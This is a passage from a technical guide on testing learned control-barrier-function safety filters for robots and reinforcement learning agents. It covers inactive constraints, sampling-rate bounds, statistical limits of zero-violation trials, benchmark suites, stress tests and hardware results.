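| Constant interventions, low return | The margin is too large or η is too small | Whether h usually exceeds margin/η |
| Frequent slack | Actuator limits or an invalid barrier | Whether the executed action was at its limit |
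| Residuals outside the margin | The policy has left the data | Where and when the misses occur |
| Violations between control steps | Sampling is too slow | h at a higher rate than the controller's |

### A constraint that has no effect

The barrier condition restricts the action only through L_g h, so it places no limit on the action where L_g h is zero. For example, suppose a cart has position x and velocity v, its action u is its acceleration, and h = 1 − x² − v². L_g h is then −2v. If the cart is at rest at x = −1, both h and its rate of change, −2xv − 2vu, are zero for every u. Every action satisfies the condition, including an acceleration of −2, which pushes the cart out of the safe set. If the controller holds this action for a tenth of a second, the cart reaches x = −1.01 with a velocity of −0.2, and h falls to −0.06. At the next step, L_g h is no longer zero, and the filter accelerates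 the cart back towards the safe set. The controller may then switch rapidly between the two actions, which engineers call chattering.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, prove that such states are common. If g is constant and a single smooth h defines a closed and bounded safe set, every level of h from zero up to its maximum contains at least one. The filter is also inactive when L_g h is small but not zero, because no allowed action can then break the condition. This happens when

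‖L_g h‖U < L_f h + α(h),

where U is how far the allowed actions extend in the direction that lowers h. Deep inside the safe set this is harmless, but near the boundary it can cause violations. Their remedy is to use two barriers that never lose the action's effect in the same state. On a real quadrotor with 60 updates per second, a single barrier led to oscillation and violations, while two barriers kept the quadrotor safe.

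An earlier experiment shows how large the swings can be. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, flew a 33-gram quadrotor whose policy set the thrust 5% below the level needed to hover. The filter had to keep the drone off the floor but updated only every 0.167 seconds. Its thrust command jumped between 14% below and 37% above the hover level, and the drone left the safe set.

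They tested three remedies:

- A penalty pulled the action towards a known safe backup as L_g h shrank. This reduced the swings to between 0.2% below hover and 2% above, and the drone stayed safe.
- A rotated safe set moved the problem states away from where the drone settled. The drone stayed safe without chattering.
- Five linear barriers replaced the original one. The drone briefly left the smaller set they defined but stayed in the original set. This remedy gave up a large part of the original safe set.

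An error in the code can produce the same signature. A wrong limit in h makes the constraint too loose, and a slack penalty that is too small lets the filter violate a constraint it could have met.

### Margins, slack and residuals

If the filter intervenes constantly, the tester can replay the recorded states and proposed actions through it with the margin set to zero, which needs no new runs. If most interventions disappear, the margin is the cause. If they remain, either η is too small or the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions. A high intervention rate with a high return can be normal for an agent that keeps its filter, so repeated unsafe proposals are not always a fault.

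The agent can also get stuck without violating any constraint, when the policy and the filter cancel each other out. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron list this deadlock and constraints that no action can meet as open problems for strict CBF filters.

When slack appears, the executed action helps identify the cause. If the action is at its limit, the condition required more than the actuator could deliver. The margin may be too large, or the barrier may assume stronger brakes than the car has. If the actuator still had room to reduce the slack, the slack penalty is too small.

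Coverage, the share of model errors that fall within the margin, shows whether the margin still fits the policy. If a margin designed to cover 95% of errors covers only 80%, the policy has probably moved to states where the model is worse. The tester should also calculate coverage separately for states near the boundary and for each part of the run, because an acceptable average can hide a cluster of misses near an obstacle. In the 150-second physical runs in *Neural Barriers*, with online learning alone, the predicted residual closely matched the measured one only from about 35 seconds on.

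### Violations between control steps

A sampled controller checks an action at one instant and holds it until the next. Yun and colleagues point out that these checks imply safety in between only if the control rate is high enough. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with updates every 0.167 seconds travels 33 centimetres between checks, so it could hit a thin pole even though h is positive at both checks. A simulator should therefore record h at every physics step, and a hardware test needs a sensor that runs faster than the controller.

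A bound on the motion between updates gives a sufficient control rate. If the state changes at a rate of at most V and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, the state can move by at most

(V/L)(e^(LΔt) − 1)

in Δt seconds. For V = 2 and L = 3, this is 0.034 at 60 updates per second and 0.43 with updates every 0.167 seconds.

To allow for this movement, the designer can enforce h ≥ d instead of h ≥ 0, with a small positive d. In their paper on inactive filters, Brunke and colleagues show that with α(h) = ch, the system stays in the original safe set if the state moves at most cd/(KM) between updates, where M is the largest magnitude of L_g h and K is the Lipschitz constant of the filtered policy. With c = 2, d = 0.1, K = 5 and M = 1, the limit is 0.04, so 60 updates per second are enough but about 6 per second are not. A chattering policy has a very large K, so there may be no workable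 d.

The bound is conservative. In the simulation, the guarantee held at 10,000 updates per second. At 100 per second, the required tightening d left the filter without a solution, yet the two-barrier filter behaved almost the same without any tightening. A designer who uses such a rate is therefore relying on test results, without a proof.

### What zero violations prove

Suppose that each episode fails independently with probability p. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

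p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Thirty episodes without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) reports no constraint violations in 300 trials of a supervisory controller that also has a formal guarantee. The trials alone put the failure rate below about 1%, and any stronger claim depends on the assumptions behind the guarantee.

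Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the total rises to about 47,400. At ten seconds each, 30,000 episodes would take 83 hours on a real machine, not counting resets.

The episodes must be independent and come from the conditions in which the filter will be used. A thousand steps in one episode don't count as a thousand trials, because consecutive steps have similar states and model errors. The bound applies only to the filter that was tested. A bound on how often the whole training procedure produces an unsafe filter depends on the number of training runs, and three runs with no failures allow a failure rate of up to 63%.

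Starting episodes near the boundary can make testing more efficient. Suppose that only 1% of normal episodes come close to the boundary, and that failures happen only in those. Then only about three of every 300 normal episodes test the filter. If 300 episodes that start near the boundary all finish without a failure, the failure rate among such episodes is below 1%, and the overall rate is below 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often normal episodes come close to the boundary, and the test episodes must approach it at the same speeds and from the same directions as real ones.

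### Two benchmark suites

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides three small simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves only vertically, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The task is to hold a position or follow a path, with limits on the state, the action or both. The suite supplies the equations of motion, so a tester can compare a learned L_f h and L_g h with the values computed from those equations. The suite can also vary masses and lengths, add noise to actions and measurements, and apply external forces.

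Yuan and colleagues used the cart to compare how much of the time several methods spent violating constraints. A CBF filter with a learned correction started from a model whose parameters were 150% too high. It needed far less training data to reduce violations than a model-free agent with a learned safety layer, although the two were similar after training. The test systems have at most six state variables, so good results on them do not show that a method works on a walking robot.

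*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier Safety Gym suite. Simulated vehicles and legged robots move to goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding pillars, hazardous areas, vases and moving objects. In other tasks, walking robots must stay below a speed limit. These tasks test whether a method works despite contact forces, clutter and many state variables.

The usual score in Safety-Gymnasium is the total cost per episode, and the published comparisons set a limit of 25. An agent can enter hazardous areas in every episode and stay within that limit, so anyone testing a barrier has to count the individual violations. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real applications. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says safe-control-gym may be better than the original Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation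 to reality, because it can simulate more of the imperfections of real robots.

### Comparing methods fairly

A comparison should use the same constraint for every method and calculate all violations from the recorded states with one script. If each method is measured by its own h, a difference in units or limits can look like a difference in safety. The mismatch between costs and violation rates in Kushwaha and Biron's results shows why a common measure is needed.

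The count of safety violations should start with the first action on the system, including actions taken to collect data for the model. Suppose that a filter's designer collects 10,000 random transitions, of which 20% are unsafe, and that training then adds no violations. The filter's total is 2,000, while a Lagrangian agent that is unsafe in 1% of 150,000 training steps has 1,500. A chart that starts when the filter is switched on would show zero violations for the filter and 1,500 for the Lagrangian agent. Violations in a simulator should be reported separately, since they harm nobody but mean that the method needs a simulator.

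A tuned Lagrangian agent is a necessary baseline because it needs neither a barrier nor a model. On Walker, it was much safer than Kushwaha and Biron's filter. It should have the same training budget as the filtered agent, and a cost limit of zero if the filter aims for zero violations, as in CAPSULE's experiments. In Ji and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% relative to ordinary PPO. On Point Goal, one of their navigation tasks, it still exceeded the cost limit by half.

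It also helps to compare the learned filter with two simpler ones, one that uses the nominal model without a margin and one that uses a fixed worst-case margin. If the learned filter is no safer than the first and at least as cautious as the second, learning has brought no benefit.

### A stress test

1. Freeze the filter and record all the measures under normal conditions.
2. Start episodes in states just inside the boundary that the barrier marks as safe, including some in which the system is moving outwards.
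3. Replace the trained policy with one that always proposes the action that lowers h fastest. A well-trained policy may hardly ever need the filter.
4. Change the mass, friction, delay and sensor noise one at a time, in growing steps, until the first violation. Record each breaking point and the coverage just before it.
5. Change the conditions during a run, for example by adding a load, to see whether an online learner adapts in time.
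6. Combine the changes and report the worst combination as well as the average.

Good performance under one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of good performance under another. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained against adversarial disturbances to its actions withstood random noise in those actions but performed less well when the pole length changed.

Delay deserves its own test because it can defeat a filter with a perfect model. Take the cart that moves 0.1u per step towards a wall, with η = 0.2, and let the agent always demand full speed. Without delay, the distance to the wall shrinks by a fifth at each step. If the filter uses a measurement that is k steps old, the distance d follows

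dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.2dₜ₋ₖ.

If the cart starts at rest half a metre from the wall, a delay of one step is harmless. With a delay of two steps, its distances from the wall are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.004 metres, and it eventually reaches 2 centimetres inside the wall. The filter would record no slack and no error in the predicted motion per command, because the fault is that the measurement is out of date. Reducing η to 4/27, or about 0.148, is enough to prevent the overshoot.

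### Evidence from hardware

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) measures the gap between simulation and a real robot. The filter uses a dynamics model to enforce limits on the robot's joints, and the study tests two versions of the filter's objective.

| Violations per second | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.14 | 10.04 |
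| Filter, first version | 0 | 0.80 |
| Filter, second version | 0 | 1.32 |

The two versions were equally safe in simulation, but the first, which tolerated model errors better, did better on the real robot. It removed 92% of the violations there. The remaining 0.80 per second (48 per minute) were all violations of joint speed limits, whereas simulation had shown none.

Published hardware tests of filters with learned models are fewer and smaller. In Kalaria and colleagues' racing-car test, the best filter still left about two unsafe time steps per trip. *Neural Barriers* reports physical tests in which a robust high-order CBF that adapts to uncertain dynamics violated its constraint when the dynamics changed sharply, because it did not capture the residual accurately enough. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid with CBF-RL but ran it without a filter, so their test covers only the trained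 policy.

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran a filter with a learned residual on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter adjusts the velocity command that the robot's walking policy receives. To train the residual model, they recorded the robot walking without obstacles and compared its motion with the commands. A generative network learned the distribution of the differences, using the recent history of states and commands to account for delays. In controlled tests, the filter consistently outperformed an ordinary discrete-time CBF. Outdoors, the robot walked safely among pedestrians using only its own sensors.

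A robot that dodges people may receive commands that were rare in training data collected on an empty floor. The filter also requires the barrier condition to hold only on average. A theorem uses this condition to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The bound depends on the variance of h and on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. If the robot starts 1 metre from the boundary, with η = 0.01, a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per step and a largest shortfall of 10 centimetres, the bound is about 0.02% for 10 steps but 77% for 100. For a longer walk, the evidence for safety has to come mainly from the number of trials without a safety violation.
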